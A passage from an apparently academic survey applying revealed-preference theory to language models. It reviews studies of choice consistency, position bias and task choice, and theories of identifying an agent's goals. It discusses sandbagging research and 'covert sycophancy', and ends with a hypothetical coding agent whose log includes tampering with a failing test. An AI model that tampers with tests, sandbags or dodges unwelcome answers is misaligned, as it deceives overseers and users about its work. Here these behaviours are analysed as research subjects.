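| Transitivity | Favour a over c if it favours a over b and b over c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

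"Completeness" here requires a model to answer A or B, so a model can fail it even if it has a complete ranking of the portfolios.

The transitivity scores are high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, and every other model scored at least 0.957. Random picks would score about 0.5, because the researchers scored only sets of three portfolios in which two of the comparisons formed a chain. But the test was fairly easy, because one portfolio was better in both return and risk in a third of the comparisons, and averaging results over the two presentation orders removed cycles caused only by the portfolios' positions.

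The low reflexivity scores are weaker evidence against the choices fitting a goal than they seem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000 because it almost always gave the same label when the two portfolios were identical, and in those cases either portfolio was a best option.

Position matters more when the portfolios differ, because a model that picks the same position in both orders picks a different portfolio each time. Buchanan and Foster found that the open-weight models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. The models did it in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Each of these reversals is a contradiction if we rule out ties, but if we allow ties, they are what we would expect from a model that is almost indifferent and breaks ties by position.

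Independence of irrelevant alternatives was the other weak point. If the odds between two portfolios change by a factor of r, where r is at least 1, the score is 2/(1 + r). Gemma 4's score of 0.122 therefore corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of 1.2.

A large change in the odds may barely affect what a model picks. If the probability of picking x over y falls from 99.9% to 99%, the odds change tenfold and the score is about 0.18, yet the model nearly always picks x. Buchanan and Foster's training experiments suggest that decisive models score lower for this reason. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, with different targets for how strongly their choice probabilities should respond to differences in utility. As the target rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

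If a model never picks the added portfolio, random utility requires the probabilities of picking the other two to stay the same, so even a small shift is hard to reconcile with it. Chang and colleagues rejected random utility for two newer models.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk. For a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, they assumed the utility function

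V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, between 0.003 and 0.011.

Rewording the prompt could change β by much more than β differed between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a slightly different one, and 0.00015 when a compact list replaced the sentences. The list asked the same question as the original and gave the same facts about each portfolio. With the original wording, the model should lean towards a portfolio with a 10% return and a 15% standard deviation over one with 16% and 40%, but with the list it should lean the other way.

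The estimates are accurate when the right answer is known. After training Llama 3.1 8B to follow a β of 0.0045, the researchers measured 0.00456 on menus it had not seen. With a target of 0.0001, they measured 0.000087. The estimation method alone is therefore unlikely to explain the sixtyfold difference between wordings.

Asking for an explanation before the choice increased the influence of position in all four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, even relative to the influence of return and risk. In Qwen 3 8B, the advantage also switched from the first option to the second.

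### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues had models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose, so that each choice had a consequence for the model, unlike picking a portfolio. They tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. The pairs were drawn from 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora. Another experiment used 720 pairs drawn from 180 tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

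The model got each pair once, in random order, and had to pick one option. The researchers measured coherence by the share of sets of three options in which the picks formed a cycle. There were 2,400 such sets.

Cycles between questions were rarer in more capable models. The correlation with a general index of AI capability was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models that favoured one position most strongly, the correlation was −0.60. For work tasks, leaving out seven such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

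The position of the options affects this measure because the researchers counted the models' actual picks without correcting for it. A model that always took the first option would in effect pick at random from each pair. Wang and colleagues argue that such a model is incoherent whatever causes the cycles. They are right if position overrides a preference, but not if it only breaks ties. Fewer cycles could therefore mean more consistent preferences, fewer near-ties or a weaker effect of position.

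The table gives the position effect for six models in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings. A 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1.

| Model | Advantage when choosing questions | Advantage when choosing work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | First option, 483 | First option, 964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second option, 263 | Second option, 639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Second option, 284 | First option, 196 |
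| Claude Opus 4.6 | Second option, 162 | First option, 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | Second option, 62 | Second option, 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Second option, 64 | First option, 16 |

Given two equally attractive work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first about 99.6% of the time. Given two equally attractive questions, GPT 5.4 would pick the second about 59% of the time.

Models that reasoned before answering had smaller position effects. Their effects averaged 94 points for questions and 101 for work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that did not reason. This seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster, who found that reasoning made position matter more. But Buchanan and Foster prompted four small models to explain themselves, while most of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested had learned to reason in training. Those models also tended to be more capable overall, which may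 explain part of the difference.

After removing the position effect, Wang and colleagues found that models preferred explaining concepts and solving technical problems to recommending products or making ethical judgments. Among work tasks, they favoured professional, scientific and technical services over real estate. The models agreed more about questions than about work, with a typical pair's rankings correlating at 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for industries.

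Nearly every model's favourite category was a set of 20 "leisure" questions. To make them, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that might have prompted those texts. The models may have preferred these questions partly for their wording, since an AI model wrote them and people wrote the others.

Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, by about 310 points. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. But the models always had another question to answer, so their choices do not show what they would say to a user who asked only the unwelcome one. The models themselves also judged which questions had unwelcome answers, and the researchers acknowledge that some related feature of the questions could explain the avoidance.

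A third experiment tested whether models avoid tedium. Each model made 900 choices between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing metaphors, crossword clues and joke expansions of acronyms).

When tedious and less tedious tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. A preference for writing less cannot explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of task equally. The size of the difference correlated with capability at 0.83 among nine models that always reasoned and 0.58 among nine that did not, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

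Some developers publish similar results. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, include task choices made by Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The choices cover five task dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

Researchers disagree about which choices count as revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios, and treated the scenario choices as revealed. In one scenario, the model must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wang and colleagues object that this choice is still hypothetical, because the model has no reason to think the trolley is real. Making the model do the task it chooses ensures that it gets what it chose, unlike describing a scenario, but does not prove that doing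 the task matters to the model.

### Separating goals from beliefs

When outcomes are uncertain, a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A doctor who declares a patient healthy may think the disease is unlikely, or may think it is likely but consider a false alarm worse than a missed case.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. For each patient, the model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in the other it either decided whether the patient had the condition or deferred the decision. The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort.

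The researchers then estimated the loss each model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of disease is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected losses are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose the disease.

Yamin and colleagues treated each decision as a pick of the best action, subject to some random error, not as a complete list of acceptable actions. They chose the costs that made each model's decisions most likely. Their consistency score is the percentage of decisions that were best given the model's stated probability and a particular set of costs.

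| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from its decisions | Costs estimated when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own goals poorly. They usually claimed to weigh missed cases more heavily, relative to false alarms, than they did in their decisions. For diabetes, the weights that GPT-5 reported with minimal effort matched none of its decisions, while the estimated weights matched 98.6%. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help.

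The researchers estimated the costs from the same decisions they then scored, so a high score in the middle column does not always mean that a model weighed the errors carefully. A model that always deferred would get 100% if the estimated cost of deferring was zero, and some models did defer almost every time in some of the medical domains.

The last column gives the results when the prompt repeated the probability that the model had given in the other conversation. This added no information beyond the model's own estimate, but its decisions became more consistent and it deferred less often, so the estimated cost of deferring rose. The model therefore followed a fairly consistent rule with each prompt, but the rule differed between the two prompts.

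These findings depend on the stated probabilities being close to whatever the models used when they decided. The researchers tested this by adding random errors to the probabilities. Errors averaging about 10% changed the typical estimated cost ratio by no more than 2.5%.

When prompts stated the costs of each error to steer the models, the estimated costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high effort was the most likely to get close to the requested costs, and DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

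Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the requested costs exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs each model seemed to have adopted. Some of this rise was inevitable, because they had estimated those costs from the decisions they were trying to explain.

Giving the models accurate probabilities seemed to change how they traded one error against another, as well as what they believed, even though the prompt only supplied facts. If only their beliefs had changed, the researchers could have predicted the improvement from the better probabilities. But those predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual results (−0.26). When the researchers also allowed the estimated weight on each error to change, the correlation was 0.75.

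### Do measured preferences predict later behaviour?

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five leading models' preferences between entities and then tested whether those preferences affected other behaviour. The researchers were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model can sandbag in pursuit of its own goals only if its preferences influence what it does. Earlier experiments often told models how to behave, which makes it hard to distinguish preferences from obedience, so the researchers gave no such instructions.

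All five models had highly consistent preferences under two measurement methods. When simulated users asked for donation advice, every model tended to recommend the entities it preferred. All five also refused more often when a user asked them to recommend a donation to an entity they preferred less.

The effects on performance were weaker. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no significant difference. On longer tasks that required a series of actions, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

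Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a similar gap. They estimated seven models' utilities from choices between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of other choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But when they used preferred outcomes as an incentive to work harder on a task, they found no reliable effect, as Wang and colleagues report.

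Preferences may still affect effort in some settings. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models worked towards a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. This does not necessarily contradict the null result on performance from Slama and colleagues, because a model could give up sooner on some tasks without doing worse on those it finishes.

The link is strongest where the later behaviour most resembles the original test. Recommending a charity means choosing between entities, so a ranking of those entities should predict the recommendation. The ranking need not predict how well a model does a task, because the model may have learned to do its best whatever the reward.

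### Why the results seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The studies report scores that look comparable but have very different benchmarks:

| Study | Measure | Result for random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Runs of 25 purchases with no GARP violation | Close to 0% |
| Buchanan and Foster | Chains of two comparisons that agree with the third | 50% |
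| Wang and colleagues | Sets of three options that form a cycle | 25% |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Choices that estimated utilities predict | 50% |
| Yamin and colleagues | Decisions that estimated costs predict | About 33% |

Knowing how random choices score is not always enough to compare experiments. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* shows that random choices can score the same on two sets of budgets while an agent with unstable tastes scores differently on each. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and the model the same tasks, but the problem still affects their comparison with human scores from earlier experiments.

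The same model could also do well in one experiment and badly in another because of how each handles position. Suppose a model ranks most options clearly but chooses by position when two are close. If researchers average the results from both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did, the effect of position cancels out and the model looks transitive. If they offer each pair once in random order, as Wang and colleagues did, any three close options will form a cycle a quarter of the time.

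An experiment will find more contradictions if many of its menus offer options that are close in value than if many have one clearly better option. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, position decided none of the easy comparisons but 42% of those where the estimated utilities were equal.

The prompts differ in whose preferences the model is supposed to use. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and find the solutions it liked most. Buchanan and Foster asked about "your annual financial portfolio", which may lead a model to repeat standard investment advice. Wang and colleagues asked which question the model itself would prefer to answer. A model could choose consistently under all three prompts while following a different goal under each.

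Forcing a model to choose can also create preferences that disappear when it has another way to answer. Many models rarely took a side in Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas once they could give a neutral answer. The medical experiment also let the model defer instead of choosing a diagnosis, but deferring could reflect a judgment that both diagnoses were too risky rather than indifference between them.

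The small-improvement test could separate near-ties from real contradictions if the experimenter offered each pair in both orders. If the model's choice still depends on the order after the experimenter substantially improves one option, the model is sometimes picking an option that it ranks lower.

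## What a passed test leaves open about the goal

When an agent's choices pass a test, at least one preference fits them. An observer who wants to know the agent's goal usually also hopes to conclude that only one preference fits and that the agent is really pursuing what this preference ranks highest, but each of these conclusions needs separate support.

| Claim | What it needs besides the recorded choices |
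|---|---|
| Some preference fits the choices | A source of strict comparisons, such as ruling out ties, since otherwise every record of single picks passes |
| Only one preference fits | A limited class of possible preferences, and menus varied enough to tell them apart |
| The agent pursues that preference as a goal | Assumptions about how to describe the options and how the agent turns goals into choices |

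### From some preference to one

Suppose an agent without ties picks x from {x,y} and x from {x,z}. Two rankings fit these choices: x > y > z and x > z > y. Observing a choice from {y,z} would rule out one of them and so *identify* the agent's preference. *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2020) defines choices as identifying a preference within a class if all the preferences in the class that fit the choices make the same strict comparisons.

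If the agent may be indifferent between some options, choices from all three pairs are not enough to identify its preference. When it picks x over y, y over z and x over z, four preferences fit: the strict ranking, one in which only x and y tie, one in which only y and z tie, and total indifference. With ten options and consistent choices from all 45 pairs, 512 preferences fit, because each of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking may or may not be tied.

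*Revealed preference and identification* (Gorno, 2019) studies this problem for agents that choose some of the best options but not necessarily all of them. Gorno considers this a good assumption for empirical work, although it makes preferences much harder to recover. The main theorem guarantees identification under conditions on both the class of preferences and the menus. Both matter, since in the three-option example neither ruling out ties nor adding the third menu was enough by itself.

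### Learning a preference from more and more pairs

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, a later version of *Preference Identification*, ask what an observer can learn by offering an agent ever more pairs of options and recording one pick from each. Their main condition, *local strictness*, requires that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Total indifference fails this condition because it contains no strict comparisons. A consumer who always wants more satisfies it, since adding a little to x makes it strictly better than y.

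If two preferences differ, local strictness ensures that some pair of options separates them. Suppose preference A ranks x at least as high as y, while preference B ranks y strictly above x. Chambers and colleagues also assume continuity, which means that a strict comparison still holds after small enough changes to the options. B therefore ranks everything near y above everything near x. But by local strictness, A ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y, and by continuity it also ranks all options close enough to x′ above all options close enough to y′. If the observer offers one option close to x′ and one close to y′, the agent's choice rules out either A or B.

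The observer will eventually offer such a pair if the experiment is *exhaustive*. In an exhaustive experiment, the options offered come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and any two of them appear together at some point.

These results apply where options can vary by small amounts, as with quantities, probabilities and dates. When the options are separate outcomes, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, no preference is locally strict, because no option has another close to it. The observer then has to rule out ties or find out what the agent would refuse.

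Even with local strictness, the observer can fail to learn part of a preference. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the agent prefers larger numbers, and the observer never offers 0 itself. If the smallest number offered so far is 0.01, the choices also fit a preference that ranks 0 equal to 1, has its lowest point at 0.005, and rises from there. Offering small enough numbers rules this preference out, but others with a lowest point even closer to 0 still fit, so the observer never learns that the agent ranks 0 last.

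The preferences in this example are all locally strict, but their limit, in which 0 ties with every other number, is not. Chambers and colleagues therefore require the class of preferences to be *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. They show that many standard classes are closed, including discounted utility over time with suitable bounds on how fast utility rises with consumption.

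If the class of preferences is closed and the experiment is exhaustive, the observer can select, at each stage, any preference in the class that fits the choices so far. As the choices accumulate, the selected preferences converge to the same limit regardless of which ones the observer selects. If the agent chooses by a preference in the class, the limit is that preference.

Convergence only guarantees an ever better approximation. Kübler and colleagues show that if the agent's preference is continuous and more is always better, a finite number of choices can settle a particular strict comparison for good. Suppose an agent values a bundle by multiplying its two quantities, so it prefers (4,4) to (6,2). The observer offers a slightly smaller version of the first bundle, (3.9,3.9), against a slightly larger version of the second, (6.1,2.1). The agent picks (3.9,3.9). Any preference for more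 that fits this choice must satisfy

(4,4) ≻ (3.9,3.9) ≽ (6.1,2.1) ≻ (6,2).

The observer now knows how the agent ranks (4,4) and (6,2) without having offered either. With enough choices, the observer can predict the agent's pick from nearly every new pair.

### Estimating a preference from noisy choices

If the agent makes mistakes, there may be no preference in the class that fits every choice. Chambers and colleagues then choose the one that contradicts the fewest. For n choices from pairs, the *Kemeny distance* between a preference and the record is

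d = (number of choices the preference contradicts) / n.

For example, suppose an observer wants to know what amount of money now an agent values as much as $100 in a year. The agent turns down $60, $70 and $90 now to wait for the $100, but accepts $80, $85 and $95. No single value fits all six choices. A value between $70 and $80 contradicts only the refusal of $90, so its distance is 1/6. Every value outside that range contradicts at least two choices, so the estimate is between $70 and $80.

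This estimator converges to the agent's true preference if the observer draws options at random from the whole range, the probability of drawing a tied pair is zero, and the agent is more likely than not to pick the better option in any pair that isn't tied. The observer does not need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, or on which pairs.

Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of choices required when the class has a finite VC dimension, which means roughly that it is not flexible enough to fit every pattern of choices. To get within a distance η of the true preference with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs a number of choices of order

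(1/r²) ln(1/δ),

where r depends on η. It is the smallest advantage, in the expected share of choices explained, that the true preference has over any preference at least η away. If r halves, the bound is four times as large. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.25% only doubles it.

The assumption that the agent usually picks the better option can fail for language models that choose by position when two options are close in value. If the order is random, such a model picks the better option in these pairs only half the time, so collecting more of these choices may not reveal how it ranks the options.

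### Why every behaviour maximizes something

Even a perfectly identified preference may not be a goal. One argument for this conclusion starts from the freedom to describe options in as much detail as one likes:

1. An observer may describe each option as a whole history: everything that has happened so far, together with the action the agent takes next.
2. No history occurs twice, so no option appears on more than one menu, and the choices cannot contradict each other.
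3. Whatever the agent does, it therefore maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a history if the agent takes the action it would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise.
4. Some behaviour has no goal behind it. A garden sprinkler with a faulty timer switches on at odd moments but isn't trying to achieve anything.
5. So an agent can maximize a utility function without having a goal.

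The argument still holds if we rule out ties for the best option, because the function in the third step makes the agent's action strictly better than every alternative.

Rohin Shah used this argument to criticize a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices violate certain axioms will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, as in a money pump. Some people concluded that advanced AI would be goal-directed, meaning it would consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Shah replied that the axioms alone do not imply this, since even aimless behaviour can satisfy them.

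Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes Shah's conclusion. One reason to expect such a force is that developers often train AI systems by scoring outcomes, which penalizes wasted effort. This is a good reason to expect goals about outcomes, but it relies on knowing how developers train the system, so it does not justify inferring such goals from the choices alone.

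An observer can also reject the first step and insist on describing the options so that the same ones recur. Suppose a museum robot goes from hall A to hall B, from B to C, and from C back to A, using battery power each time. If the options are locations, the robot seems to rank B above A, C above B, and A above C, so it fails the test. It passes if the options are whole histories. But the robot may be leading a tour. The circuit would then be its goal, and describing the options as locations would be a mistake. The observer needs a reason, apart from the choices, to prefer one description.

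### The guest who declines the largest slice

Redescribing options can also be the right response to an apparent contradiction. Amartya Sen imagined a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. These choices violate WARP, but the guest may like cake and think it rude to take the largest slice.

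Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest chooses a small slice of cake over a medium one, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also offered. These choices are inconsistent if "a medium slice" is the same option on both occasions, but not if "the largest slice available" and "a slice smaller than the largest" are different options.

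Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept Sen's point but show that a test is still possible once the observer specifies the norm. They represent a norm as a list of the options forbidden on each menu. A choice then reveals a preference only over the other permitted options. When the guest is offered a small and a medium slice, the norm permits only the small one, so taking it reveals nothing about whether the guest prefers the medium one. When a large slice is added, the norm permits both the small and the medium, and the guest takes the medium. A preference for larger slices explains both choices.

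The guest could still fail this test by taking the small slice when there are three, but the medium slice when the host adds an even larger fourth. The norm permits either slice both times, so the choices contradict each other unless the guest likes the two equally.

This only works if the observer has grounds for the norm other than the choices it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, the observer could invent a norm afterwards that forbade everything the guest did not take, and every record would pass the test.

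### Goals and flawed planners

Even if everyone agrees on how to describe the options, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, which includes all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy that specifies what the agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann write about inferring people's preferences, but their proofs do not depend on the agent being human.

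Suppose an observer already knows the entire policy, so further observation cannot help. For any reward function, there is still a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward function and planner together. They find that several absurd explanations are very simple:

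| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Every action is worth 0 | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward |
| The action the agent takes is worth 1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The action the agent takes is worth −1, any other 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The argument is about program length. If a program specifies a reward function and a planner that fit the behaviour, a few extra lines can apply the planner to the reward and generate the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table. These explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits.

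Reversing a goal also takes very little extra code. If a reward function and planner explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward function and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. For example, the explanation that a losing chess player is trying to win but plays badly is about as simple as the explanation that the player is trying to lose and is good at it.

A program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold for languages that can express these few operations briefly, but someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation takes a single character.

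They also conjecture that explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and their judgements vary with culture and even with the order of questions. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it.

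An assistant that acts on a mistaken goal could get poor results. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that if an assistant knows nothing about the true reward, any policy it follows risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational. Revealed preference theory makes a very strong assumption of this kind, that the agent always picks a best option. They consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to achieve a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

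### Narrowing down the possible goals

The simplest reply to the triviality argument is to restrict the class of goals before looking at the choices. An observer might assume that the agent cares only about money, or only about which of several outcomes occurs. Options then recur, so choices can contradict each other, and with enough suitable choices the observer may identify a single preference. But the true goal may lie outside the class. Chambers and colleagues suggest starting with a wide class and checking whether the estimate falls within a narrower one. For instance, an observer who suspects that an agent discounts the future at a constant rate can estimate its preference without assuming this, then check whether the estimated discount rate is constant.

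Preferring simple goals also helps identify the agent's goal, but only if the observer restricts how the agent might turn goals into choices. For example, if the observer assumes that the agent is competent, a goal of losing at chess no longer explains a player who usually wins. But a competent agent could still have the goal of doing exactly what it does. A preference for simplicity may not rule that goal out, because it may have a short description, such as "make the moves that a player trying to win would make".

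Predictions about new situations can distinguish between goals that fit the same observed choices. Suppose a cleaning robot follows the same route every day. It may be trying to clean the floor or to repeat a fixed sequence of movements. If someone moves a chair into its path, the observer should expect it to go round the chair if it is trying to clean, and to bump into the chair if it is repeating the sequence. The observer has to make these predictions in advance, because afterwards they could always revise the sequence to include whatever the robot did.

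Even successful predictions cannot separate a goal from its opposite combined with a reversed planner, because the two predict the same behaviour everywhere. Their predictions would differ only if the agent became better at planning. A chess player who wanted to lose but had been winning by mistake would then start to lose, much as further training could change the recommendations of Kops and Tsakas's adviser. An observer may reasonably dismiss the reversed planner as absurd, but that judgement rests on assumptions about how agents work, not on the choices themselves.

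A successful prediction is also stronger evidence of a goal when the new situation differs more from the ones used to infer that goal. Zhou and Ackerman's estimated utilities predicted language models' other choices well, but not their effort. Success with choices alone is weaker evidence of a goal than success across different kinds of behaviour would be.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

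Some researchers have tried to measure directly how strongly a system pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, whether it relies on behaviour or on a model's internal workings.

Their main behavioural target is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well the hypothesis that it is maximizing a given utility function predicts its actions. A mouse that heads for cheese in a maze scores highly for the goal of reaching cheese, and one that wanders at random scores zero. But if the maze contains no cheese, nothing the mouse does affects whether it reaches any, so every behaviour scores zero and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.

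Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal the observer is measuring. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and an observer can always describe the goal in more detail. With two mice, each may base its moves on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

Looking inside the system raises other problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes, so a pattern that indicates the goal in one may be absent from the other. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese.

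To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. This is limited evidence that goals are undetectable, because other methods might succeed. The work they criticize used models' activations, the signals inside a network as it processes an input, rather than raw weights.

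Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's way of modelling it, not a property of the system alone. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. They also accept that existing measures can be useful in practice, in suitable settings, if researchers state their assumptions.

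Their criticism is right that the measure needs a modelling framework, but that doesn't necessarily make it arbitrary. Observers who agree on the options, the possible goals and the agent's abilities can check which goal best predicts its behaviour, and they should get the same answer. They can also reduce some of the uncertainty about abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

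The possible descriptions of the mouse's goal are also rival hypotheses, and some predict different choices. If the mouse ignores white cheese and runs to yellow wax, it was following the colour. If two descriptions predict the same choice in every situation the mouse could face, no behavioural measure can distinguish them, but an observer who only wants to predict the mouse's choices does not need to distinguish them.

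## Which consistency standard to use for AI objectives

The same record of choices can fail one of these tests and pass another, so an observer studying an AI system's objective has to choose a standard before looking at the results. The table compares six standards. A rejection is wrong if the agent always picks a best option under a single ranking, and an acceptance is wrong if the agent doesn't.

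| Standard | What the observer needs | Agents it wrongly rejects | Agents it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rationalization | Every acceptable option on each menu | Agents with ties, if the record omits tied options | Agents that would contradict themselves only on menus nobody offered |
| Weak rationalization within a restricted class of preferences | One pick per menu, and grounds for the restriction | Agents whose preference lies outside the class | Erratic agents, if the class allows many ties |
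| Strict ranking on coarse data | A set of options that contains each pick | Agents with ties | Agents whose contradictions the coarse sets hide |
| Limited consideration | One pick per menu, and a rule about attention | Agents whose attention breaks the rule | Most random choosers, if the menus are few |
| Random utility | Choice frequencies on overlapping menus | Agents that break ties differently on different menus | Agents that pick every option equally often |
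| Best-fitting objective, tested on new cases | Choices to fit, a list of candidate goals, and new choices to predict | Agents whose goal is not on the list | Agents with another goal that predicts the same new choices |

The random utility test also depends on how a log groups actions. A log might record several different edits as "edited a file". *Random Utility with Aggregation* shows that choices can follow random utility over the individual edits even when no distribution over rankings of the categories explains how often the agent picks each category. An observer who tests the categories could therefore reject an agent that would pass if the individual edits were tested.

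Linear programming cannot handle the either-or statements that make limited consideration hard to test. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) therefore writes the test as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

### Six choices by a coding agent

Suppose an AI agent maintains software, and one of the tests that check the code is failing. The agent may be able to fix the code, tamper with the test so that the faulty code passes, ask a person, or stop and report the failure. A log shows one pick from each of six menus:

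| Choice | Menu | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix, tamper | Fix |
| 2 | Fix, tamper, ask | Tamper |
| 3 | Fix, ask | Fix |
| 4 | Tamper, ask | Tamper |
| 5 | Ask, stop | Ask |
| 6 | Fix, ask, stop | Fix |

The standards give different verdicts on this record:

| Standard | Verdict | What follows about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rationalization, with each pick as the whole choice set | Fails | No preference fits |
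| Weak rationalization, if stopping must be strictly worst | Passes | Fixing and tampering tie, and asking is no better |
| Weak rationalization, if fixing must be strictly better than tampering | Fails | No preference in this class fits |
| Strict ranking, if the log describes choice 2 only as "fixed or tampered" | Passes | Fix, tamper, ask, stop |
| Limited consideration, with an attention filter | Passes | Tampering ranks above asking |
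| Random utility | Cannot reject | None |
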